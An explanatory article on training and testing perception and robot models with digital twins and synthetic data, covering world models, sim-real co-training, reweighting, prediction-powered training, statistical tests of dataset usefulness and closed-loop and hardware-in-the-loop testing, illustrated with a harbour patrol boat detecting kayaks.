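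Reconstructions can look very realistic because their textures and clutter come from the actual place. They also need less computing than detailed physics simulation, according to *Digital Twin Validation for ADAS*, an article by Digital Divide Data, which sells data-labelling services. But someone has to record the place first, and the program reproduces only the scene's appearance. It does not separate a kayak from the water, so people or another program must label the objects.

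Engineers can mainly vary the camera's path, and only within limits. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports that Gaussian splats break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the recording lacks the necessary views. Changing the light is also difficult. Liu and David point out that reconstructions often assume fixed materials and estimate the lighting separately, which makes the scene less realistic. The engineers could use the patrol boat's footage to produce a convincing harbour on a calm evening, but they already have images of those conditions.

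### Learned world models

A world model learns from recordings how scenes look and change, and then generates new scenes. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model for driving, based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar scans as well as camera images.

Engineers using Waymo's simulation model can change what the car does to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. They can also rearrange the lanes, traffic lights and other road users, or ask in plain words for snow or dusk. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant on the road. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo uses such simulations to prepare its driving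 software for rare events and to test that software.

This range is far wider than that of a reconstruction, and developers don't have to build unusual objects, such as an elephant, by hand. But the method needs a huge amount of training video and a lot of computing. Long scenes are especially hard because they need more computing and their quality becomes unstable, so Waymo made a more efficient variant of the model for them.

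Errors in a world model are harder to find than errors in a simulator with hand-written physics. If a physics simulator makes wet rubber too warm, an engineer can look up the temperature and correct it, but a world model has no such number. Waymo says its model can generate situations that its cars never observed. A simulated lidar scan of an elephant, for example, is therefore an educated guess, and Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely such scans match real ones. The model also doesn't provide exact labels, because it outputs pixels and lidar points without a list of objects. Developers have to rely on the layout they requested, which the model may not have followed exactly, or run a detector on the output.

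In robotics, a world model would typically take a camera image and a motor command and predict the next image. It could show a robot arm reaching for a mug on a hundred different tables without anyone modelling the tables. Contact is difficult to predict because whether the mug slips depends on friction and grip force, and neither is visible in a video. The world model might show a firm grasp where a real mug would fall, and a controller trained on those images would learn to grip too weakly.

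I expect written physics with some randomization to be the best choice for the patrol boat. The engineers need thermal images in rain but have nothing suitable to reconstruct, and a world model trained mostly on ordinary video will have learned from few thermal images of kayaks.

### A lidar detector trained only on a twin

Shahbaz and Agarwal's experiment is the clearest test of whether data from a detailed twin can replace real data. The site was Königsworther Platz, a junction in Hannover, Germany, where five lidar sensors had recorded the traffic. They trained one detector on 8,000 synthetic scans from the twin and an identical one on 6,496 real scans. They then tested both on finding cars in the same 1,624 real scans, which neither had seen in training.

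The detector trained on synthetic data had an average precision of 44.74, and the one trained on real data had 42.70. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The difference is 2.04 points, or 4.8% of the lower score. Digital Divide Data's article gives the difference as "nearly five percentage points", more than double the actual gap.

The real training scans came from the same recording of the same junction as the test scans. That makes the result more impressive, since the detector trained on real data had the advantage of training on the same buildings, scanned by the same sensors, and quite possibly on some of the same cars. However, Shahbaz and Agarwal also built their twin to match this junction, so the experiment doesn't show how well the twin's data would work anywhere else.

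It is also unclear why the synthetic data did better. The synthetic set was 23% larger, and Shahbaz and Agarwal credit its size in one paper and the consistency of its labels in the other. Training on only 6,496 synthetic scans would have helped separate the two explanations. Each detector has only one score, so the two-point gap could also be partly luck.

They tried a second site, on the UCLA campus in Los Angeles. A detector trained on 8,000 synthetic scans scored 63.18 for cars on the real test set, better than most published results for that dataset. The published detectors had different designs, though, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of the synthetic data.

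Chen and Kuo reported less favorable results for the same twins in November 2026. They entered a contest that allowed only synthetic data for training and reserved real recordings for validation and for measuring properties such as typical object size. The Hannover twin averaged 220,297 points per scan, close to the 219,265 in real scans, but its cars were about 15% shorter than real cars and had roughly half as many points. When Chen and Kuo rebuilt the objects at their real size and density, the car scores of three detectors rose from about 0.56 to 0.63 on real validation scans. They concluded that most of their gain came from correcting the data rather than the detector.

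Their entry won the Hannover track, but its success with cars didn't extend to every class. Its average precision over all seven classes was only 0.205 out of 1, and it stayed near zero for buses and motorcycles.

The contest also scored how realistic each team's synthetic scans were. Chen and Kuo raised their score from 0.589 to 0.947 by matching the number of points in each small block of space. Comparing one set of real scans with another gives 0.949. Only about 29% of the points came from the twin, and a program scattered the rest at random within the blocks, so a high similarity score for whole scans is very weak evidence that the cars in them look like cars. Shahbaz and Agarwal offered related scores as evidence for their twin, though some compared the detector's internal features instead of raw points.

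### Choosing the scenarios

Developers also have to decide which scenes to generate. Copying the real frequencies wastes most of the effort. If one image in 5,000 shows a kayak in heavy rain at night, a set of 100,000 images will contain about 20.

Developers can oversample rare cases. In the Hannover twin, Shahbaz and Agarwal raised the number of motorcycles, vans, buses and trucks. In the Los Angeles twin, they put an average of 13.9 objects in each scan, compared with 9.2 in the real data, mainly to include more of the rare classes.

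Another approach is to find what the current model gets wrong and generate more examples of it. On validation scans from Los Angeles, Chen and Kuo found that two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were on bollards, bins, sign posts, shrubs and parked bikes. The twin had none of these, so the detector had never learned that they weren't people. Chen and Kuo added eight kinds of street clutter to the training scenes, without labels. At the Hannover site, the first detector trained this way improved the pedestrian score by 0.062 on validation scans but by only 0.009 on the test set. This approach fixes failures that developers have already found, which may be less common in the next set of data.

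Oversampling has a side effect, because a model also learns how common each kind of object is in its training data. Suppose the patrol boat's model estimates the probability that each warm spot in the image is a kayak. In the real harbour, 1 spot in 100 is a kayak, and the rest are gulls, buoys and waves. The developers generate 10,000 spots, half of them kayaks. A faint, long shape appears in 60% of kayaks and 10% of other spots.

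| Spots with the faint, long shape | Kayaks | Other things | Share that are kayaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 training spots, half of them kayaks | 3,000 | 500 | 86% |
| 10,000 real spots, 1 in 100 a kayak | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |

The model learns to assign an 86% probability to a kayak when the true probability is 5.7%. It may have learned accurately what kayaks look like, but its base rate is wrong.

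Reweighting corrects this. During training, the program multiplies the error on each example by a weight that depends on its class *c*:

$$w_c = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(c)}{p_{\text{train}}(c)}$$

Kayaks get a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and everything else gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. The 3,000 kayaks with the faint shape then count as 60 and the 500 other spots with it count as 990, as in the real harbour. The model's estimate of the chance that a spot with this shape is a kayak should then be about 5.7%.

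A weight of 0.02 nearly cancels the influence of the kayaks the developers generated. They can instead train without weights and correct the model's probabilities afterwards. The model's 86% means odds of 6 to 1. Kayaks and other spots were equally common in training, but the harbour has 1 kayak for every 99 other spots, so the corrected odds are 6 to 99, which is again 5.7%.

Both corrections require the developers to know how often kayaks really appear, and a crew that misses kayaks in the dark will underestimate that rate. The corrections also assume that oversampling changed only the number of kayaks. If the simulated kayaks are all closer and warmer than real ones, no per-class weight will help.

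The port authority may still want an alarm at 5.7%, since hitting a kayaker is much worse than a false alarm. It should choose that threshold knowing that about 94 of every 100 such alarms will be false. How many real images to mix with the synthetic ones is a separate decision that comes up in retraining.

### Drone recognition

Armed forces are now applying these methods to recognizing drones. In *Synthetic and federated training*, a feature for the trade site Army Technology, Thomas (2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering real-time learning on the battlefield to counter new threats. Footage of enemy drones is often too sensitive to move, and it is slow to label.

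Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes one response, a partnership between the French company AI Verse and the Swedish company Scaleout. AI Verse renders labelled battlefield images using programmed physics to simulate effects such as heat signatures, lens distortion, motion blur and haze. Developers use these images to train a first model before they have enough real footage. Scaleout then provides federated learning, in which each site trains the model on its own recordings and shares only the changes to the model, so the raw footage stays on site. AI Verse says that defence organisations working in Ukraine use or are testing its images, but the article gives no figures for how much the images improved recognition.

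The US Army is starting in a similar way with the XM30, a planned infantry fighting vehicle. According to Army Technology, it has hired Duality AI, maker of the digital-twin simulator Falcon, to develop a system that detects and recognizes drones threatening the vehicle. The team will train the first version on data from Falcon's virtual sensors and then test it in virtual environments, according to NextGen Defense's *Counter-drone simulation*. This lets the developers try different sensor arrangements before the hardware is ready for field tests. US Special Operations Command wants to go further and is looking for a "self-service" platform to generate synthetic data for its drones' computer vision, according to DefenseScoop's *synthetic data* page.

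However, real footage is becoming easier to get. Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of drone video from the war in Ukraine (Hale, 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*). In September 2026, Ukraine also opened battlefield data to British companies that develop AI for drones (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Such data may reduce the need for synthetic images for drones and cameras already common in that war. They help much less with a new sensor on a vehicle like the XM30, because nobody has flown a drone past that sensor yet.

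## Retraining on a mixture of real and synthetic data

The port authority's engineers can now render a hundred thousand thermal images, but they have only a few hours of real footage. Before they retrain the detection model, they have to decide how much each kind of data should count. Developers usually write this choice as a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\, L_{\text{syn}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{real}}(\theta)$$

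Here θ stands for the detection model's parameters, and *L*<sub>syn</sub> and *L*<sub>real</sub> are its average errors (losses) on the synthetic and real images. The weight α runs from 0 (real data only) to 1 (synthetic data only). In practice, the training program picks each example from the synthetic set with probability α and from the real set otherwise, which has the same effect. *HyperSim* (2026), a framework for training robots, uses α = 1 when a robot starts work without any real training data, and sets α slightly below 1 when a little real data is available. If the patrol boat's engineers pool 500 real images with 100,000 synthetic ones, α is about 99.5%. They can lower α by showing the model the real images more often.

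### Bias and variance

Both losses are estimates. Another 500 real images would have given a somewhat different *L*<sub>real</sub>, and this variation is the variance. A huge synthetic set gives a very steady *L*<sub>syn</sub>, but a steady answer to a slightly different question. If *R* is the loss that a model would have on unlimited data of one kind, the mixed loss is on average

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] = R_{\text{real}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\big[R_{\text{syn}}(\theta) - R_{\text{real}}(\theta)\big]$$

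and, with *M* synthetic and *N* real images whose individual losses have standard deviations σ<sub>syn</sub> and σ<sub>real</sub>, its variance is

$$\frac{\alpha^2 \sigma_{\text{syn}}^2}{M} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2 \sigma_{\text{real}}^2}{N}$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the twin and reality, and the bias is α times this term. Rendering more images increases *M*, which shrinks the first part of the variance. The bias doesn't depend on *M*, so only a better twin or a smaller α will reduce it.

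Suppose the model has to learn a single number, the average contrast between a kayak and the water. Contrast varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, and the engineers have practically unlimited synthetic images. The table gives the typical error of the learned number, in grey levels.

| Real images | Weight α on synthetic images | Twin 2 levels too bright | Twin 6 levels too bright |
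| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

With 25 real images and a fairly good twin, an equal mixture of real and synthetic images beats either kind alone. With the worse twin, the engineers should give the synthetic images only about a tenth of the weight, and even then they gain very little. With 100 real images, the equal mixture does slightly worse than the real images alone, even with the better twin.

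A neural network is more flexible than this example allows. If it can distinguish rendered images from real ones, perhaps by their noise, it can learn a separate contrast for each. The bias in the objective then does not necessarily carry over to its outputs on real images.

### Robots trained on both kinds of data

Most of the evidence on mixtures comes from robotics, where real training data are expensive because a person has to repeatedly steer the robot through a task. Each recording is called a demonstration. A policy is the program that learns from demonstrations how to turn camera images into movements, and co-training means training it on real and simulated demonstrations together.

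In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried this on six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid, such as moving an object from a counter to a sink. They recorded 50 real demonstrations per task for the arm and 20 for the humanoid. They also recorded a modest number of simulated demonstrations by hand, and software adapted these to new object positions to produce 10,000 per task for the arm and 1,000 for the humanoid. The simulated scenes were "digital cousins", which have the same robot, goal and kinds of objects as the real scene but don't copy it exactly. The team also had tens of thousands of older simulated demonstrations of other kitchen tasks.

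Policies trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 45.3% of real trials on average. Adding the digital cousins raised this to 81.1%, adding the older data instead raised it to 76.8%, and adding both raised it to 83.2%. A good part of the gain from adding both came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the average still rises from 52.4% to 79.8%.

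When the humanoid had to move a cup, success was highest, at 95%, with a weight of α = 99% on simulated data. At 99.5% and above, success fell to as low as 60%, and an even mixture also did worse than the best setting. Simply pooling the 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations would give α = 98%, so the best setting was close to no reweighting. Rendering the simulated scenes from a default viewpoint, instead of roughly the real one, lowered success from 95% to 70% on the cup task and from 67% to 56% on the sink task. Both results were still better than training on real data alone.

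Another of their tests resembles the patrol boat's problem with rain. The team removed every real demonstration in which the object stood in the middle of the workspace, but kept such cases in the simulated data. They then tested the policies with the object in the middle. Adding the simulated data raised the humanoid's success rate from 43% to 100% and the arm's from 11% to 28%. Synthetic data can therefore teach a model to handle conditions missing from its real data, though the arm still failed in most trials.

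In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied one task in more detail. A robot guided by two cameras had to push a T-shaped block across a table to a marked position. The researchers trained policies on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations combined with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, at several relative weights of real and simulated data, and tested each policy in 20 real trials.

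| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The best mixture's score was the highest of eight, so luck probably raised it a little, but luck could hardly explain the whole rise from 2 to 14. With 150 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded every time without simulated data. Adding simulated data lowered its score slightly, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

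The team then repeated the experiment with a second simulator standing in for reality, which allowed 200 trials per policy. More data from the first simulator helped up to a plateau, which rose only with more data from the second. The policies' error in predicting the right movement on new examples roughly followed a power law. Doubling the simulated data reduced this error by about 18%, and doubling the "real" data reduced it by about 33%. Under a power law, the error would keep falling toward zero, which can't happen if the simulator has a fixed bias. The error did seem to level off slightly at the largest dataset sizes.

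In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulator accuracy contributes. Their robot hand picked objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorted them by colour. They combined 100 real demonstrations with about 1,500 simulated ones from either a carefully calibrated simulator or one with nominal settings and tape-measured positions. The simulated movements either followed human demonstrations or came from a motion planner.

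When trained on real data alone, the robot succeeded in 52% of 50 trials. Adding data from the calibrated simulator with human-like movements raised this to 86%, while adding data from the uncalibrated simulator with planned movements raised it to only 58%, a gain of three trials. On average, calibration added 18 percentage points and human-like movement added 10. The gap between 52% and 86% is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error. The test also favoured simulation, because 26 of the 50 trials used lighting, belt speeds or objects that were in the simulated data but not the real data.

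Wei and colleagues examined where a policy's movements came from, as did Liu and colleagues. The robot mostly moved as in the real demonstrations when they covered the situation, and tended to move as in the simulation when they didn't. Liu and colleagues stress that they base this finding on selected trials. If the same pattern holds for the patrol boat, the model will rely on the twin most in rain at night, where the engineers have no footage to check the twin against.

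### When a mixture doesn't help

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, took two large robot models already trained on many other tasks and retrained each on a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. On a pick-and-place task, the stronger model succeeded in 71.9% of trials after training on real data alone and in 68.8% after training on the mixture. The difference was two trials in 64, so the simulated data didn't help but did no clear harm. The mixture did help this model on the other three tasks.

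In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations for each of three tasks and tested each policy in 30 real trials.

| Task | Real only | α = 98.4% | α = 90% | α = 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting a nut | 11 | 17 | 11 | 16 |
| Putting away a mug | 8 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
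| Hanging up a mug | 6 | 8 | 13 | 7 |

The paper reports an average of 15.3 successes in 30 for co-training, but this counts only the best weight for each task. The average over all nine mixtures is 11.6, compared with 8.3 for real data alone. A team that can't try several weights on the real robot should expect a result closer to 11.6. The best weight also differed between tasks, even though the robot and the amount of data were the same.

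Simulated data can make a policy worse when they look like real data but call for different actions. In experiments with two simulators, Wei and colleagues removed all visual differences but kept the difference in physics, and the success rate fell. Adding an input identifying the simulator eliminated the drop. Lei and colleagues changed the weight, friction and size of objects but kept their appearance similar, and on two of three tasks the policies did worse than when the appearance differed as well. A policy that can't distinguish simulation from reality will sometimes push with the force the wrong one requires, but if it treats them as entirely separate, it learns nothing from the simulation. Lei and colleagues therefore labelled each example as real or simulated and trained the network to make its other internal features similar for both. With the best weight for each task, this raised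 the average to 21 successes in 30.

The patrol boat's engineers could easily add such a label. It would help the model learn that real dinghies on calm evenings are cooler than simulated ones, but not how real rain differs from simulated rain, because there are no real images of rain to learn from.

### Synthetic data first, or both together

The engineers could also train the model on synthetic images first and then fine-tune it (continue its training) on real images only. This is convenient if several harbours want to start from the same model and add their own footage.

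On the pushing task, Wei and colleagues got better results from training on simulated and real data together than from training on simulated data first and real data second. Fine-tuning a co-trained policy on the real data afterwards brought no consistent improvement. They suspect the fine-tuning made the policy fit the few real demonstrations too closely, and they note that the result may differ for a model that learns many tasks.

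I think another reason not to fine-tune the patrol boat's model on real data alone is that it could get worse at rain. The real footage shows only calm evenings, so the last stage of training would not penalise errors on rainy images. Training on real and synthetic data together keeps the rainy images in use until the end.

### Updating a fielded model

The engineers may later want to add an ability to a model already in use. Suppose people start riding electric surfboards in the harbour and the model misses most of the surfboards. The engineers render 20,000 images of surfboards and continue the model's training on these alone. The model soon finds surfboards, but it may get worse at finding wooden boats, because the same parameters serve both abilities and the training program adjusts them only to reduce errors on surfboards. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic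 forgetting.

The simplest protection is to keep old data in the mixture, both real and synthetic. Shi and colleagues built a version of this into their method. They first trained each robot model on real and simulated demonstrations together. Then they let it practise in the simulator by reinforcement learning, while a second term kept measuring its error on the real demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, L_{\text{real}}$$

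The first term falls as the robot earns more reward in the simulator, and the second rises if it drifts away from the real demonstrations. The factor β sets the balance between them. Average success in real trials rose from 40.0% with the plain mixture to 64.0% with this method for one model, and from 45.9% to 66.1% for the other. The method adds both simulator practice and the second term, so these comparisons don't show how much forgetting the second term prevented. Each score also comes from a single trained copy of the model.

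Whatever protection the engineers use, they have to retest the old abilities, and an overall score isn't enough. Suppose a test set has 900 craft of the old types and 100 surfboards.

| | Old types found | Surfboards found | All craft found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 87.5% |
| After the update | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90.0% |

The overall score has improved, but the model now misses 90 craft of the old types instead of 45. The engineers will see this only if they keep the old test images and compare the two versions of the model for each type of craft and each kind of weather. They should compare false alarms in the same way, since a model just trained on 20,000 surfboards may start to mistake driftwood for them.

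### Prediction-powered training

Training on a mixture of real and synthetic data trades bias against variance. Prediction-powered training instead tries to remove the bias by measuring it on a small set of real examples. Ruah and colleagues recommend this correction to the training loss for the error that remains after calibration. They contrast it with fine-tuning because it uses the real data to measure the error in the synthetic loss, while the synthetic data provide most of the training signal.

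Take a mobile-phone mast that has to aim its beam at a phone. The input *x* is the phone's position, *y* is the best direction according to measurements, and *f*(*x*) is the best direction according to the twin. The engineers have *N* measured positions and a much larger number *M* of positions that only the twin has labelled, marked with a tilde. The corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{PP}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell_\theta\big(\tilde{x}_j, f(\tilde{x}_j)\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell_\theta(x_i, y_i) - \ell_\theta\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

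where ℓ is the loss on one example. The first sum is the ordinary synthetic loss, and the second is the average difference between the real and the synthetic loss on the measured positions. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.20 on the positions that the twin labelled. On the measured positions, its loss is 0.32 against the measurements and 0.22 against the twin's labels. The twin makes the model look 0.10 better than it is, so the corrected loss is 0.30.

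On average, the two terms that use the twin's labels cancel and leave the real loss, however bad the twin is. They cancel only if the measured positions are a fair sample of the positions in the large set. On the patrol boat, engineers could recreate each real scene in the twin and compare the losses, but footage from calm evenings would correct the twin's errors only for calm evenings.

The corrected loss can still be noisy, because the engineers estimate the correction from few examples. If the twin's labels are close to random, the correction varies a lot, and training on the real data alone works better. A tuned version multiplies both terms that use the twin by a factor λ:

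$$L_\lambda(\theta) = L_{\text{real}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell_\theta\big(\tilde{x}_j, f(\tilde{x}_j)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_\theta\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Setting λ = 0 trains on real data only, and λ = 1 applies the full correction. The program picks the λ that should give the least noisy result. The loss is unbiased for every λ, but not for every α in the simple mixture.

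*Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2024) tested these methods on two problems. The first was locating a phone inside a building from the strength of its Wi-Fi signals, using about 2,100 real measurements from one floor. A neural network, rather than a twin, supplied the missing labels. Pooling the real and predicted labels gave larger errors than training on the real labels alone, and so did the basic and tuned corrections.

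The basic and tuned corrections used half of the real labels to train the labelling network, which left only the other half for measuring its bias. The cross version uses all of the real labels for both. It divides the real data into several parts, trains a labelling network on all parts but one, measures that network's bias on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. This requires training several networks. The cross version clearly beat training on real labels alone, and a tuned cross version was best when labels were scarce.

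The second problem was choosing beams for a mast with up to 300 antennas, using labels for 300 or 3,000 of about 38,000 positions. Pooling again brought no gain, the basic correction brought some, and the tuned cross version did best. The "real" labels came from a detailed ray-tracing simulation, so the experiment tested the method's statistics but not its performance on an actual mast.

A single correction can also fail when the twin is accurate in some places and inaccurate in others. In *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning*, Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) simulated a city in which a crude twin always pointed the beam straight at the phone. This is right when the phone is in view of the mast but often badly wrong when a building is in the way. With few labelled positions (as few as 150 out of 30,000), simple pooling and the basic correction both had a higher test loss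 than training on real data alone. Both did very well in the open but poorly behind buildings. The tuned correction used a single λ for the whole city. This λ fell to zero during training, so the correction ignored the twin everywhere.

Their solution was to choose a separate λ for each context. The program then relied on the twin for phones in view and on measurements for the rest, and did about as well as the best other method in each context. Somebody has to define the contexts beforehand, and each needs some real data. For the patrol boat, the obvious contexts are dry and rainy weather, and there is no real data for rain.

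### A test of whether synthetic data help

Given how mixed these results are, engineers need a way to check a particular synthetic dataset without using up much real data. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, propose a statistical test for this. The engineers train one model on the real data and another on the real and synthetic data together. They run both on the same new real examples and calculate, for each example, the difference

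$$\delta = \text{loss of the real-only model} - \text{loss of the model with synthetic data}$$

A positive δ means that the synthetic data helped on that example. As usual in statistics, the test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the synthetic data are useless, and looks for evidence against it. There are two ways to state this:

- The direct null hypothesis is that the average of δ over all real conditions is zero or less.
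- The symmetry null hypothesis is that δ is as likely to take any positive value as the corresponding negative one, for example +0.3 and −0.3.

Tao and colleagues describe the test as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 1/α is at most α, where α is the accepted rate of false positives (not the weight in the mixture). The test therefore uses the same threshold as the drift detector for a network twin. It stops as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, which is 10 if the engineers accept a 10% risk, and they conclude that the synthetic data is useful. As with that detector, frequent checks don't raise the risk.

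For the direct hypothesis, the gambler bets on each new example. If losses lie between 0 and 1, wealth changes as follows:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} \times \left(1 + \mu\,\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

where μ is the size of the bet. With μ = 1 and an improvement of δ = 0.2 every time, each example multiplies the wealth by 1.1, and 25 examples take it past 10. If losses can be much larger than 1, the formula divides δ by twice the largest possible loss, and the wealth grows very slowly.

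To test the symmetry hypothesis, the program averages δ over a batch of real examples, then flips the sign of each δ at random and averages again. If the hypothesis is true, the flips don't change how the average is distributed. The gambler bets that the flipped average will be smaller than the original. At a 10% risk, a first win multiplies the wealth by 1.93 and a second by 1.45, and 19 wins in a row take it past 10. A loss in the first round cuts it to 0.07. More flips require only computing time. If the wealth within a batch falls to half or less, the program moves on to a larger batch of new real examples and carries over the remaining wealth.

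Tao and colleagues tried both versions in three experiments, all with a 10% risk.

| Experiment | Training data | Cases where synthetic data did not help | Useful cases found by the symmetry test | Useful cases found by the direct test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple classification | 100 real and 50 synthetic examples | 427 of 1,000 | About 61%, after 1,024 examples on average | Fewer for the same amount of data |
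| Scheduling data packets in a network | 10 real and 30 simulated episodes | 101 of 200 | 78%, after 88 episodes on average | 72%, after 144 episodes on average |
| Predicting maps of signal strength | 64 detailed and 192 crude maps | 73 of 196 | 46% after 50 maps, 51% after 227 on average | 4 of 123 after 400 maps |

The "real" data in all three experiments was also simulated, so the team could determine which datasets were useful. The symmetry test's false positive rate never exceeded the 10% limit, though it reached 9.6% in the third experiment. The test missed many useful datasets, so falling short of the threshold is weak evidence that a dataset is useless.

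The symmetry test is fast because it assumes that synthetic data can't make the model worse on average, and that if the data don't help, δ is symmetric around zero. The experiments cast doubt on the first assumption. In the 427, 101 and 73 cases where the synthetic data didn't help, the average of δ was zero or negative. An average of exactly zero would be a rare coincidence, so most of those datasets probably did at least slight harm.

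If the harm is evenly spread, the test remains safe, because the flipped averages will usually exceed the original one and the gambler will lose. The test can mislead when the harm is rare and large. Suppose synthetic images reduce the patrol boat model's loss by 1 on 99% of real images, but increase it by 200 on the remaining 1%, which show kayaks straight ahead. The synthetic data are harmful, because they raise the average loss by about 1. But a batch of 50 images has a 60% chance of containing none of the rare ones. In such a batch every δ is +1, so almost any flip gives a smaller average, and after 19 rounds the synthetic data pass the test as useful. They will pass in at least 60% of attempts, even though the engineers asked for a risk of 10%. The guarantee still technically holds, since δ is not symmetric, but the engineers wanted to know whether the model had improved.

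The direct test would be very unlikely to make this mistake. With losses of up to 200, it could do so only if more than 800 images in a row contained none of the rare cases, and the chance of that is about 1 in 4,000. However, it needs far more real footage to approve a dataset that does help. Engineers can reduce the amount needed by choosing a loss with a narrow range. When Tao and colleagues scored the signal maps from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted area of good coverage overlapped with the true one, the direct test found 96% of the useful datasets after 40 maps on average. The new score also changed which datasets counted as useful, reducing their number from 123 of the 196 to 93, so the port authority should first decide which errors matter most on the water.

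## Testing the retrained system inside the twin

The port authority's engineers now have a retrained detection model and want to know how often it would miss a kayak. They test it in the twin in four stages, starting with the model alone and then the whole simulated system. Next they run the boat's real software in the twin, and finally they connect the boat's real computer and camera mount.

### From fixed images to real hardware

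An open-loop test runs the model on fixed inputs, such as 5,000 simulated thermal images held out of its training, so its answers don't affect which image comes next. The test takes minutes, and the engineers can break the results down by craft, distance and weather. If the model finds 97% of wooden boats but only 60% of kayaks in rain, the gap shows most clearly in this test, because no other part of the system can mask the error. The engineers should also degrade some of the images on purpose. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that real inputs come with noise, data dropouts and faulty equipment, and that AI models often fail on them in unexpected ways.

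In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change the simulated world and therefore the model's later inputs. Suppose the camera mount turns automatically to keep a detected craft in the picture. The model processes four frames a second and misses a jet ski in 48 of the 480 frames from a two-minute encounter. If the misses are scattered, the camera stays on the jet ski, but they may come as six two-second gaps. A jet ski crossing 50 metres away at 10 metres per second moves 20 metres, or about 22 degrees, in one gap. That takes it from the centre of a 40-degree picture to beyond its edge, and the next images show empty water. An open-loop test on footage that kept the jet ski in view would give a detection rate of 90% in both cases.

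Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, included gaps in detection when they trained a small drone in simulation to intercept other drones using a single camera. The simulated detector switches at random between detecting and blind states, so it misses the target for periods at a time, and these periods are more frequent at greater distances. A simulated flight ends if the drone goes four seconds without detecting its target. The trained drone later intercepted manoeuvring aircraft in real flight.

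Small errors can also build up over a run. If a steering program holds a course half a degree off, each decision looks almost right in an open-loop test, but after a kilometre the boat is nearly nine metres off its line. By then it may be closer to the quay than in any training image, and the program steers even worse there.

Neither kind of test has to use the software that will run on the boat. The engineers can use a research copy of the model, and most simulators pause the simulated clock while the model computes, so a slow program can take as long as it needs. *Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024), which trains drones to fly among obstacles, keeps the simulated clock running while the drone plans its next move, because the delay between seeing and acting limits how fast the drone can safely fly.

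Running the boat's actual software in the twin exposes faults in the code around the model. That code may shrink images differently from the training code, or let old messages pile up so that the marks on the officer's screen lag behind the craft. The engineers can also cause faults deliberately. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "failure path" tests, in which testers feed in invalid data, slow the network or use up the memory, and check that the system recovers or fails safely. On the boat, the engineers might unplug the virtual camera for ten seconds. They could accept a blank screen with a warning, but not a frozen picture that looks live.

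Even with a running clock, the drone simulator only approximates the delays, because the drone carries a different computer from the one used in training. The engineers therefore connect the boat's own computer and camera mount to the twin. This is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. If the camera is turning at 30 degrees per second and each detection arrives 0.2 seconds late, software that combines the old detection with the camera's new direction places the craft 6 degrees off, or about 15 metres at a range of 140 metres. The error disappears whenever the camera is still. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), any test without the actual software on its intended operating system and processors risks missing important failure modes.

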